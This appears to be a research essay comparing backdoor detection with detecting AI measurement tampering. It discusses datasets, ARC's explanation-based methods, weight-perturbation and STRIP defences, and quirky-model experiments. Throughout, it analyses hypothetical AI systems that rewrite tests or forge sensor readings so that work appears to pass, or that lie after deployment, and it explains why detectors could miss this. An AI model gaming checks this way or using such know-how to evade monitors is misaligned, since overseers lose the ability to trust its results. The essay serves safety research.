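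A small calculation makes the contrast clearer. Suppose that the diamond is gone and a tamperer tries to falsify three measurements, with an independent probability $q$ of success on each. The probability of a mixed result is

$$1 - q^3 - (1-q)^3.$$

For $q = 0.8$, 48% of tampering attempts give a mixed result. An honest plan that works 80% of the time would give three positive readings in 80% of cases and three negative ones in the rest. But if the tamperer succeeds 99% of the time on each measurement, only 3% of attempts give a mixed result.

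When the tampering succeeds completely, there is no mismatch, so the clue helps only indirectly. The researcher knows that something like tampering happened in the mixed cases, and can look for what those cases have in common inside the measurement predictor. For example, when the network processes a plan to forge bank records, it may represent the possibility that the auditor will notice something, even if the forgery would succeed. Roger and colleagues base their most promising technique on this hope.

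When a backdoor fails, the defender gets no such help. Early in training, Keenan and colleagues' DEPLOYMENT tag often failed to produce the hostile reply. But the defender had no other measurement to check the model's reply against, so these failures wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

This clue isn't available in every tampering dataset either. Innocent actions rarely or never cause mixed readings in the vault, but such readings are common in the function dataset, because a function that mishandles one unusual input may pass most tests and fail one. Roger and colleagues think a dataset without this clue is considerably less realistic. However, they also wrote in 2023 that the function dataset was the only one close to a tampering problem practitioners would probably face in the near future, except that the model sees the tests. The clue may therefore be missing from one of the most practical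 cases.

Roger and colleagues have other doubts about this clue. Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail, and an AI trained to produce good measurements would have an incentive to avoid visible mismatches. The clue also doesn't show who tampered. Suppose a hacker tries to falsify the camera feeds and the AI stops the attack. If the AI had defended the cameras badly, the feeds might have disagreed, just as they might if the AI had bungled its own forgery. A detector based on this clue could therefore flag an AI for protecting the measurements.

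The technique failed when Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. They explain that a detector trained on mixed cases may learn to recognise when the overseer would find evidence of tampering, and so miss a perfect forgery. They consider the added passage unrealistic, but a capable model might work out what an overseer would find without being told.

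### Faked agreement has a different cause

The other clue builds on Christiano's idea of looking for the common cause of two sensor readings. A faked video of a person has to look coherent, but its coherence has a different cause from a real video's. Roger and colleagues hope that this kind of difference will also exist inside a network that predicts the measurements accurately.

They explain how a detector could use it with a thought experiment about "Rob the Robot". Rob understands exactly how the network works on trusted inputs, but knows nothing else. He can answer only formally precise questions, so nobody can ask him about the diamond without first defining it in terms of inputs, measurements and relationships in his model of the situation. The test has three steps:

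1. Choose an input for which all the measurements are positive.
2. Let Rob go through the computation by which the network predicts the first measurement.
3. Ask him to deduce what the network will predict for the others.

For a real positive, Rob recognises where the network computes whether the diamond is there. On trusted inputs, whenever the network computes "yes" there, all the readings are positive, so he expects the other measurements to be positive too. For a fake positive, the network arrives at the first reading in a way he finds strange, and he can't tell what the other measurements will be. Rob stands for an algorithm that researchers would have to build, perhaps with the methods ARC has proposed for explaining a network's behaviour.

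In principle, this would let a detector pass new cases that involve no tampering. An unfamiliar way of defending the diamond may involve computations that Rob has never seen. But if they feed into the usual computation of whether the diamond is there, he can continue from that point. The detector would test whether the measurements agree for the usual reason, even if some of the input is unfamiliar.

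This works only if the network computes once whether the diamond is there and uses the result to predict every measurement. It might instead work out each measurement separately, like a network that, for each test, checks only the lines of code that test runs. It might also process hard inputs in an entirely different way from easy ones. In either case, Rob could fail to recognise honest successes. Roger and colleagues aren't sure the idea is coherent without further assumptions about how the network represents the diamond. They think three of their four datasets probably offer this clue, and are unsure about the fourth, the functions dataset.

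The clue brings their position closer to Christiano's than the list of differences suggests, because Rob, like Christiano's detector, checks whether an explanation from trusted data still applies. But Rob has to explain why several measurements agree, and a backdoored classifier that gives a single answer has no such agreement. Success on that classifier therefore doesn't show whether a method can find the cause of an agreement.

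### An easier case of learning from a weak supervisor

Greenblatt (2023) argues in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* that these clues make tampering detection easier than the general problem of weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues start from the concern, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that humans will only be able to supervise superhuman models weakly. As an analogy, they train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, hoping the strong model will outperform the weaker one.

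In the general problem, the supervisor may be wrong for any reason, including simple confusion, but in tampering detection the supervisor has measurements that would be enough to determine the right answer if nobody had tampered with them. Getting that answer from untampered measurements takes no intelligence, so the researcher can ignore innocent mistakes and concentrate on tampering.

The two problems also require different assumptions about what goes on inside the strong model. Burns and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes improved if they also trained the strong model to be confident in its answers. This could work if the model represents the truth more prominently than the weak supervisor's predictions. Greenblatt replies that "what humans think" may be more prominent than "what is true", and considers this very likely in models trained on human text or on measurements that are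 often falsified. He knows of no particular reason the two tampering clues would fail in models that strongly represent their measurement predictions. He therefore thinks reliable techniques are substantially more likely to exist for tampering than for the general problem, although solving the general problem would be more valuable.

That comparison leaves open whether tampering is easier or harder to detect than a backdoor. It also rests on somewhat vague properties, since Greenblatt admits that he and his colleagues have found no precise definition of when a dataset has the right structure. A commenter on his post notes that if users rate an AI's answers, pleasing them may gradually turn into manipulating them, and there may be no sharp change of mechanism for a detector to find. Another participant accepts that such grey areas exist but expects human raters with enough resources to avoid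 catastrophic mistakes, as long as the measurements still reflect what they usually reflect.

### Tasks without redundant measurements

Both clues require rich measurements that are reliable unless somebody tampers with them. Roger and colleagues think overseers could get such measurements for many tasks. If an AI runs a power plant, for example, the most problematic everyday failures are concrete and happen quickly. The AI might buy and resell electricity instead of generating it, or hack the electricity meters.

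They acknowledge several limits. Overseers can use only short-term results, probably from less than a week in most cases, and the outcomes must be clear to humans. Some outcomes are also hard or expensive to measure more than once. If humans can recognise good AI alignment research only after somebody has found a full solution, even perfect tampering detection wouldn't catch an AI that was avoiding good research. Still, they expect tampering detection to give overseers reliable knowledge of a very broad range of outcomes.

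One published criticism is that Roger and colleagues overstate the importance of measurement tampering, because nobody can construct robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks that people want human-level and superhuman AI to do. They make their claim only for outcomes that people can measure robustly, so the disagreement is mainly about how many important tasks have such outcomes. The critic also finds the distinction between measurement tampering and other ways of exploiting an imperfect measure too unclear, but still considers the problem important and the datasets useful.

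If the critic is right, both clues will often be missing. Overseers would then have to rely on more general methods, including those that researchers test on backdoors. They would still have only a narrow trusted set, without the extra measurements that could make up for its narrowness.

### Methods that backdoor benchmarks cannot rank

Roger and colleagues' view casts doubt on whether backdoor methods transfer to tampering, but they are still optimistic that tampering can be detected. They call this optimism quite speculative, and expect that researchers can adapt techniques from neighbouring fields. One of their own baselines, fine-tuning a model on the trusted set, resembles a classic defence against backdoors. They expect it to work if the untrusted data isn't too different from the trusted data and if the truth is easier to compute than whether all measurements are positive.

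Their view also limits what we can learn from ranking methods by their backdoor scores, $B(m)$. The ranking would leave out methods that learn from contradictory measurements, the type Roger and colleagues consider most promising, because ordinary backdoor benchmarks give each input only one label or reply. To include these methods, researchers would need backdoor benchmarks with several measurements of the same outcome and attacks that sometimes falsify only some of them. They would also need untampered test inputs from outside the trusted set to test whether a method can tell tampering from novelty.

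## Does tampering use the same internal features as honest success?

A detector that reads a network's internals can distinguish tampering from honest success only if the network produces the two differently. There is some reason to expect such a difference with a backdoor, because somebody had to add a mechanism to a network that already worked. Tampering may need no new mechanism, or may only combine existing ones in an unusual way.

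### When the difference is hard to find

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the worst case with a test for prime numbers. Fermat's test picks a random number $a$ below $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes and almost every other number fails, but a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which passes by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561, all divide 560.

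Suppose people know only Fermat's test, call any number that passes it "prime", and ask an AI to find a large prime with some further property. If that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the AI may return a Carmichael number, which passes the test but isn't prime. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans after which the sensors show smiling people may return a plan to tamper with the sensors. It would predict the sensor readings correctly, yet in a sense it wouldn't know whether the people were there.

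The Rabin-Miller test is a better test for primes than Fermat's and needs very little extra computation. It also checks square roots of 1. For $a = 2$ and $n = 561$, the number $2^{140}$ leaves a remainder of 67, and $67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, which leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have a square that leaves 1, so 561 isn't prime. A computer running Fermat's test by repeated squaring already computes the 67, but the test doesn't use it, and nobody knows an obvious way to derive the better test automatically from the weaker one. Similarly, a network could contain evidence of tampering that a given detector can't recognise.

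Christiano knows of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart on a given input. But he sees only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. As a fallback, he considers protecting the sensors so well that nobody could tamper with them by accident. The part of the AI that proposes actions could then tamper only on purpose, and a detector could look there for a difference between tampering and honest success, even if the predictor showed none.

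### Why a planted backdoor should stand out

Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors, at least, should be distinguishable. An attacker wants the network to keep working on normal inputs. Small changes to the trained weights $w^*$ raise the loss on trusted inputs steeply in some directions ("sharp" ones) and hardly at all in others ("flat" ones). A backdoor that altered the weights in sharp directions would damage normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably expose it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore change the weights mostly in flat directions.

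Their detector perturbs the weights at random and checks whether the loss on a new input moves together with the losses on trusted inputs. To see what flat directions have to do with this, write $g(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on input $z$ at $w^*$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Write $H$ for the Hessian of the trusted loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. The random perturbations then have approximately the covariance

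$$\Sigma_w = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling resists a rise in trusted loss, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it pulls the weights back to $w^*$. To a first approximation, the losses on two inputs $z$ and $z'$ have the covariance

$$g(z)^{\top}\,\Sigma_w\, g(z') = \sum_i \frac{g_i(z)\,g_i(z')}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the component of the gradient along the $i$-th eigenvector of $H$, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in that direction. A large $\lambda_i$ makes the term small, because the sampling barely moves the weights in directions of high curvature. With $\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, a direction with curvature 900 gets a tenth of the variance of one with zero curvature. This would help explain why the losses on backdoored inputs vary so much.

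The central proposition is short. Choose a threshold $\tau$, and suppose that one gradient lies entirely in directions with $\lambda_i > \tau$ and another entirely in directions with $\lambda_i \le \tau$. Then

$$g(z)^{\top}\,\Sigma_w\, g(z') = 0,$$

because in every term of the sum one of the two components is zero. To this approximation, the losses on a normal input and a triggered one would be uncorrelated. The proof doesn't actually depend on flatness, since any two sets of eigenvectors that don't overlap would give the same result. Flatness comes in as the reason to expect that the sets don't overlap.

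Real gradients do overlap, and Keenan and colleagues say that complete separation is too strong an assumption. They derive a weaker condition from the share $\mu_i(z)$ of the gradient's squared length that lies in direction $i$. Define

$$S(z) = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i(z)}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}, \qquad B(z,z') = \sum_i \frac{\sqrt{\mu_i(z)\,\mu_i(z')}}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}.$$

$S$ is large for a gradient that lies mostly in flat directions, and $B$ is large for two gradients that share the same directions. For a typical trusted input $T$, clean input $c$ and backdoored input $b$, detection succeeds if

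$$R^2 A > 1, \qquad R = \frac{B(T,c)}{B(T,b)}, \quad A = \frac{S(b)}{S(c)}.$$

This assumes that the gradients never point in opposite directions along any eigenvector, which favours the backdoored inputs as well as the clean ones. It also rests on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real neural networks, whose Hessians have directions of zero curvature, so the paper presents the analysis as geometric intuition.

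They checked this on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on clean images, then added a backdoor that makes it answer "0" when an image contains a faint noise pattern. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length for the clean images, while the backdoored images needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. The weight change that produced the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions, and $R^2A$ was 1.15.

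That margin is modest. $R^2A$ is the square of the ratio between the two correlations, so under the assumption about signs, a clean image would correlate only about 7% more strongly with trusted images than a backdoored one would. The real gap was probably larger, because the backdoored gradients agreed in sign with the trusted ones less often than the clean gradients did. "Flat" is also relative here, since the 1,605 directions are only the sharpest 13% of the total. Keenan and colleagues point out that larger models may behave differently.

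### What changes when the behaviour is tampering

To make a program pass its tests honestly, a coding agent must read the task, find the relevant files, work out what the tests expect and write valid code. It needs nearly all the same skills to cheat by rewriting the tests. A model that plans to tamper may therefore use the same weights for planning, coding and predicting consequences as a model that plans honest work.

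The argument for flat directions assumes that a mechanism in sharp directions would harm normal performance. That is plausible if someone adds the mechanism by changing the weights, but a behaviour can also use existing sharp weights without changing them. The proposition is about gradients, which reflect every weight that the output depends on, including weights that were there before the bad behaviour.

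Some part of the network must still make it choose tampering, and that part could lie in flat directions if trusted tasks never use it. Whether a detector can pick this up depends on how much else tampering and honest success share. Suppose, for illustration, that 81% of the tampering gradient's squared length, weighted by $\Sigma_w$, lies along the gradient of a typical honest task and the rest is perpendicular to it. The correlation between the two losses is then $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. Two honest tasks that need somewhat different skills could easily have a lower correlation. However, $\Sigma_w$ gives flat directions more weight, so a small difference in the network there can have a larger effect on the score.

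Stealth also matters less for tampering. A backdoor must not spoil the results on clean data or testers will notice, whereas tampering makes the results look good. If a developer rewards good measurements, training puts no pressure on the model to preserve its honest performance wherever tampering earns the same reward, so the new behaviour need not be confined to flat directions.

The argument applies even less directly to a measurement predictor, which only forecasts the readings. In the vault example, researchers train the network to predict real and fake positives together, rather than hiding a second mechanism in a finished network. The predictor may learn separate ways to predict the two kinds of positive reading, or it may learn one general way of following Python code and apply it to both.

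Some evidence suggests that the weight-perturbation method still works when a backdoor shares skills with normal behaviour. Its score on the software-engineer backdoor was almost as high as on the simple tag, although the model must use a general ability to infer someone's job. But the method tracks the loss on the reply itself, and the backdoor's hostile reply is unlike any normal reply. A test on a quirky model avoids this problem because both characters, Alice and Bob, answer "True" or "False" to sums. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the right answer, so 12 + 14 makes 36. This rule presumably builds on ordinary addition, and the offline version of the method still distinguished Bob from Alice perfectly. But researchers had trained Bob's rule into the model and tied it to his name, so the test provides little evidence about behaviour that develops from the model's normal skills.

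Keenan and colleagues did the Hessian calculation only for a backdoor. A more direct test would repeat it on a tiny measurement predictor. If the gradients for fake positives lay in much flatter directions than those for unfamiliar real positives, the argument would carry over at least to that network.

### When tampering looks more ordinary than honest work

Reused features are an even more obvious problem for detectors that measure distance in activation space. Imagine a layer with only two activations. On trusted inputs both have a mean of 0 and vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 (the wide axis) and the other with a standard deviation of 0.1 (the narrow axis). The Mahalanobis distance divides each movement by the standard deviation on its axis, so three invented inputs score as follows:

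| Input | Wide axis | Narrow axis | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered backdoor | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Tampering | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest but new | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |

Tampering moves the activations as far as the trigger does, but along an axis where trusted inputs routinely vary. The honest input moves them less than a third as far, yet looks three times as suspicious as the tampering.

If both activations follow bell curves, a threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs lies at a distance of about 2.45. At that threshold, the detector flags the honest input and misses the tampering. Catching the tampering as well would require lowering the threshold to 1, which would flag 61% of trusted inputs. More trusted data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the detector already has the right mean and covariance, and the tampering is ordinary by this distance measure.

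In this example, a detector could score perfectly on the trigger while ranking tampering below most normal inputs. The numbers were chosen to illustrate this, and real tampering might well move activations along narrow axes too, but a backdoor benchmark can't show whether it does.

### Old features in new combinations

Tampering could use only features that also appear in honest work, but combine them in a way that honest work never does. For example, a coding agent may often edit test files and often report success, but not normally report success *because* it edited the tests. A detector that tracks how one step leads to another might therefore catch tampering that a detector of unusual activations would miss.

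Activation detectors can catch some new combinations of activation values that are each normal on their own. Suppose two activations represent the readings of two cameras, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation on trusted inputs is 0.99. If one activation is 1 and the other is −1, neither value is unusual by itself, but the Mahalanobis distance is about 14 because it uses the covariance matrix, which reflects that the two normally move together.

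It doesn't record more complicated relations. Let $a$ and $b$ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let a third activation $c$ be +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't, so that $c = ab$. All three have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and no two of them are correlated. Every trusted input therefore has a distance of $\sqrt{3}$. Now suppose that on a tampered input $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, yet $c = 1$, so the network treats the cameras as agreeing when they don't. The distance is still $\sqrt{3}$. A detector that had learned how the network normally computes $c$ would see at once that something else had set it. (A more flexible activation detector could learn this rule too, but in a large network there are a great many possible combinations to check.)

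ARC proposes a test of the same idea in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. One common pattern, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors sit on the same diagonal, 50 cells apart both horizontally and vertically, and a glider takes 200 steps to travel between them. In the training data, whenever the second sensor comes on exactly 200 steps after the first, one glider has passed both. On a new input, two separate gliders might trigger the sensors with the same timing. The training data already includes gliders and these sensor readings, but now the readings have two causes instead of one.

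Another of its proposed tests uses a network that detects squares in computer-drawn pictures. Usually the drawing program has an instruction to draw a square, but occasionally four separate lines form one. The final image may be the same in both cases, so a detector has to use the steps that produced it to distinguish them.

Perturbing the weights wouldn't necessarily help in these cases. A network that simulates the Game of Life could apply the same weights to every cell, and a small change to those weights would then disturb one long-distance glider and two short-distance ones in similar ways. Weight perturbation tests whether two outputs depend on the same mechanisms, but here the same mechanisms have processed a different chain of events. Keenan and colleagues' method could detect every backdoor and still miss a new combination of this kind.

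ARC applies this reasoning to deception as well. A model that predicts honestly in training and lies after deployment may use the same parts of its network for both. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After deployment, they vary with what it is trying to make people believe. ARC hopes a detector could recognise this change by identifying what makes the answers vary, but it has yet to build an algorithm that can do so for a trained network of realistic size.

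### How narrowly to define the normal reason

Even a detector that identifies causes needs a rule for how much a cause can change and still count as the normal one. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, a theorist at ARC until January 2025, describes this as one of several unsolved problems.

He expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the staff are competent and it is their job to fill the shelves, even though he doesn't know where they buy the food. He calls this a teleological explanation, one that relies on an agent's goal and its ability to achieve that goal. In a world full of agents, any concise explanation has to include some steps like this. But if the explanation for the camera footage is that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, it is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the footage.

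A narrower explanation, which mentions particular locks and guards, would exclude tampering but bring back Christiano's problem with clever new defences. The right explanation has to be somewhere between the broader and narrower ones, and Matolcsi never understood how specific ARC would make it.

The problem is especially serious for a detector that reads the policy. The model may always choose the action that it expects to give the best measurements, and it could make that choice in the same way whether the action is honest work or tampering. The detector would then need to find a difference earlier, where the model works out *why* an action will give good measurements. Backdoors don't raise this problem because the trigger is plainly the abnormal cause.

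Matolcsi raises other obstacles that affect the search for explanations in general:

- Some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data does. If the method accepts such regularities without explanation, it might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", which is exactly what needs explaining.
- The search could waste its effort. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing about gravity, and an algorithm that rewards deeper explanations might spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory.
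- An AI's success may depend on a Python interpreter, the internet or other people, none of which are in its weights.

Christiano replied in the comments to Matolcsi's post in 2026, after returning to ARC. He said that ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes, and no longer plans to decide which parts deserve an explanation. It would accept unexplained facts only about the data the network receives from outside, and would prefer simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The method shouldn't accept "this model always behaves well" as a basic fact, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

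This is a good answer to the worry that an explanation might take the model's good behaviour for granted, but it may not settle how narrow the normal reason should be. Even if we could explain every step by which a model searches for actions that produce good measurements, we would still have to decide whether a new action found by the same search counts as normal. Christiano agrees with Matolcsi that if an AI builds another AI to do the job, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the second one will be aligned.

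Another ARC researcher, replying to the same post, says false positives in mechanistic anomaly detection are among the objections that worry him most. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for what neural networks do, but less than 50% likely that finding them is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives.

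ARC's present plan also gives the defender more information than most backdoor experiments do. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If somebody could hide a mechanism in a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would fail in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms. A company that trains its own model could do this to detect tampering, whereas the defender in Keenan and colleagues' experiments receives only the finished weights.

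## Does tampering have anything like a trigger?

With most backdoors, one feature of the input determines whether the model misbehaves, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt or picture. Whether an AI tampers may depend on the whole situation. A coding agent might rewrite a test because the task is hard, the test file is writable and nobody is likely to read the changes. Each of those conditions is also common in honest work, so none of them is a trigger like the DEPLOYMENT tag in a backdoored chat model.

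Whether tampering has a trigger matters if detectors score well on backdoors by picking up the cue. Johnston and colleagues say the key difference between the two fields is that backdoor detection typically assumes a rare codeword or pattern in the input, while anomaly detection makes no assumption about what causes the odd behaviour. Some defences need such a cue by design. Finding out whether the others rely on one takes experiments, and the most useful so far use quirky models and a backdoor whose trigger is a topic.

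### Defences that act on the cue

An attacker wants a trigger that works on any image. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) used this property to detect triggered images, because the network's prediction on a triggered image hardly depends on the rest of the picture, whereas its prediction on an ordinary image does. In their first example, they stamped a square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 handwritten digits in the training set and relabelled those 600 as 7. The resulting network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of stamped digits as 7.

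To check a new image, the defender goes through four steps:

1. Copy the image many times and blend each copy with a different clean image.
2. Run all the blends through the network.
3. Compute the entropy of the predictions. This is zero if the network confidently gives every blend the same label, and about 3.3 bits if all ten digits are equally likely.
4. Flag the image if the entropy is below a threshold.

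When a clean image of an 8 is blended separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the model gives the blends a mixture of labels, but if the 8 is stamped with the trigger, it labels every blend a 7. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, the method missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

Two later defences use similar ideas. According to Keenan and colleagues, TeCO corrupts the image in several ways and looks for inconsistent robustness, and ScaleUp multiplies the pixel values to amplify traces of the trigger. All three defences change the input and watch the prediction, so none needs to read activations.

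They can fail even on backdoors if the cue is of the wrong kind. Keenan and colleagues' results include TrojanNN, whose trigger is a pattern that the attacker has optimised to activate particular neurons, and WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. These are the Defense Effectiveness Ratings, averaged here over the four image datasets, with 0.5 for a defence that does nothing:

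| Defence | TrojanNN | WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| TeCO | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Weight perturbation (best class, concordance) | 0.98 | 0.94 |

A warp adds no pixels of its own, and STRIP probably obscures it by blending in a second image. But STRIP can sometimes detect a trigger that covers the whole picture. The Blended attack spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture, and STRIP scored 0.93 against it on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.50 on road signs. STRIP seems to need a cue that survives the blending and still dominates the prediction.

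The coding agent's reasons for tampering have neither property. Suppose it rewrites the test only if all three conditions hold, and a random change to the situation upsets each condition with probability one half, independently of the others. The decision to tamper then survives only one change in eight, while an honest decision that doesn't depend on them may survive most changes. Since STRIP flags whatever is unusually stable, it would rank the tampering as less suspicious than honest work.

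The Python vault is a partial exception, because a snippet can contain something close to a trigger. If one line makes the vault's text representation always print "Diamond", that measurement will stay positive through most changes to the other lines. A version of STRIP could swap lines between snippets and look for measurements that never change. But the line alone doesn't make a fake positive, because the diamond may still be in the vault. The tester would also need to know which swaps should change the measurements. Any strong blend should change the classification of a clean picture of a digit, but it may be hard to say which changes would make an AI agent's long plan fail if it involved no tampering.

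### Quirky models: the cue selects a rule

The cue in a quirky model selects a way of answering, but the answer still depends on the question. Johnston and colleagues point to this as a difference from the backdoors that STRIP handles. Bob's answer can change with the question, just as Alice's can, so there is no constant output for STRIP to detect. In this respect, quirky models are closer to tampering than a chat model with one hostile reply is.

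Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, built the first detector for these models. At each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict the model's answer on Alice's easy questions. They then joined the probes' outputs into one vector and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for Alice's easy questions. The detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so even the normal test cases differed from the trusted ones. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 over all tasks, and close to 0.99 on the tasks where the models had become strongly quirky.

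There was a flaw in this set-up. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore made up two sets of 16 names, one "Alice-like" and one "Bob-like". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two open models of similar size, on both sets and on questions of every difficulty. The detector saw much less:

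| | Names | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted set | First 4 Alice-like names | Easiest quarter |
| Normal test cases | Other 12 Alice-like names | Hardest quarter |
| Anomalous test cases | Last 12 Bob-like names | Hardest quarter |

Every name in the test was new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a sign of anything. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the extra names did not improve detection on any task except modular addition, and often made it much worse. EleutherAI thought the original probe-based detector might still work on the new prompts, because a good probe for the answer should ignore the name, but it did significantly worse. Part of the original 0.99 therefore probably came from the names themselves.

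The uneven averages for Mahalanobis distance, 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, come from this harder version. The best offline detector, which looks for directions in which the test prompts vary more than the trusted ones, averaged 0.936 and 0.791. These averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average over all the online detectors for each task, along with anything that makes a score hard to interpret:

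| Task | Mistral | Llama | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | Mistral didn't become quirky |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | Llama didn't become quirky |
| Natural language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 | Llama didn't become quirky |
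| Population of a city | 0.909 | 0.494 | Extreme label shift |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.524 | 0.415 | Extreme label shift; Llama didn't become quirky |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | |

Llama's results are about 0.9 on arithmetic and at chance on everything else, but most of the failures have other possible explanations.

### Which failures count

On three of Llama's five non-arithmetic tasks, the model never learned to treat Bob-like names differently on the test questions, so there was no faulty rule to detect and a detector should score near chance. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their tables include them. Llama's average of 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance is the mean over all ten tasks. Without these three tasks, the mean is 0.857.

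Population has a different problem, which is that the correct answer changes with difficulty. The model judges whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants, and questions about larger cities count as easier. The right answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and for none of her hard ones. SciQ shows almost the same reversal. A detector trained on such easy questions gets hardly any examples of an honest "false", so on hard questions Alice's correct answers differ from its training data, while Bob's wrong "true" answers resemble it. Johnston and colleagues describe this shift as extreme and unintended, but they kept both tasks to see how the detectors would handle it. The shift can't fully explain Llama's failure on Population, because Mistral averaged 0.909 on the same questions.

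That leaves Sentiment as the clearest failure. It had no comparable shift in the labels, and Johnston and colleagues single it out as a case of high quirkiness and poor detection. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.541 on Llama. Some signal was still present, since the best offline detector reached 0.789 on Llama and 0.975 on Mistral. A defender might have detected the misbehaviour after collecting many cases of it, but probably wouldn't have caught the first one.

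EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging. The group argued that Llama was still "unambiguously quirky" where detection failed, so a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods would miss. That conclusion is fair for Sentiment and perhaps for Population, but not for the other three tasks. On those, the group's own measure of quirkiness was below zero, which means that at least one of the two characters didn't behave as intended. EleutherAI has since made anomaly detection a lower priority.

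### Does the detector notice the rule or the character?

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. If detectors responded to wrong answers, they should do much better on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. They didn't:

| Detector | Mistral, agree | Mistral, disagree | Llama, agree | Llama, disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
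| Best offline detector | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.766 |

(The local outlier factor compares how isolated an input's activations are with how isolated their nearest neighbours are.)

This has two possible explanations. Bob may be applying his faulty rule even when it happens to give the right answer, in which case the detectors are doing what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do. Or the detectors may be responding to the context, meaning the network's record of which kind of character is speaking, regardless of which rule the network then applies. Johnston and colleagues' experiments don't separate the two, so any preference for the second explanation is an inference.

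There is a good deal in its favour, though. The best evidence is modular addition on Mistral. The model failed to learn Bob's behaviour there, and yet the detectors averaged 0.878, and some were nearly perfect. Since the model's answers barely differed between the characters, the detectors were presumably picking up the character. The relation between detection and *class separation* points the same way. Johnston and colleagues compute

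$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ are the mean activations in the two contexts at a given layer, and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the activations for both contexts together. No detector did well with $S$ below 0.01, and few did badly with $S$ above 0.1, SciQ being the main exception. (A gap worth a tenth of the total variance can be very wide in its own direction, because the total is a sum over thousands of directions.) EleutherAI found that this separation was lower in Llama than in Mistral. It was only weakly related to how far apart the two contexts were in the model's outputs, with an $R^2$ of 0.09. So how easily one can detect Bob depends on how far his context moves the activations, and this has little to do with how much it changes the answer.

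Detectors based on what drives the answer behave a little differently on some tasks. EleutherAI used attribution patching to estimate how much replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the model's final choice between "Yes" and "No". Attention heads are the units that move information between words. On three of Mistral's tasks, a detector using these estimates did better where the characters disagreed, scoring 0.970 against 0.859 on Population, 0.940 against 0.848 on Hemisphere and 0.989 against 0.930 on natural language inference. Mahalanobis distance showed almost no difference on any of them. Over all tasks, however, the attribution detector averaged 0.841 for both groups, so the pattern isn't general.

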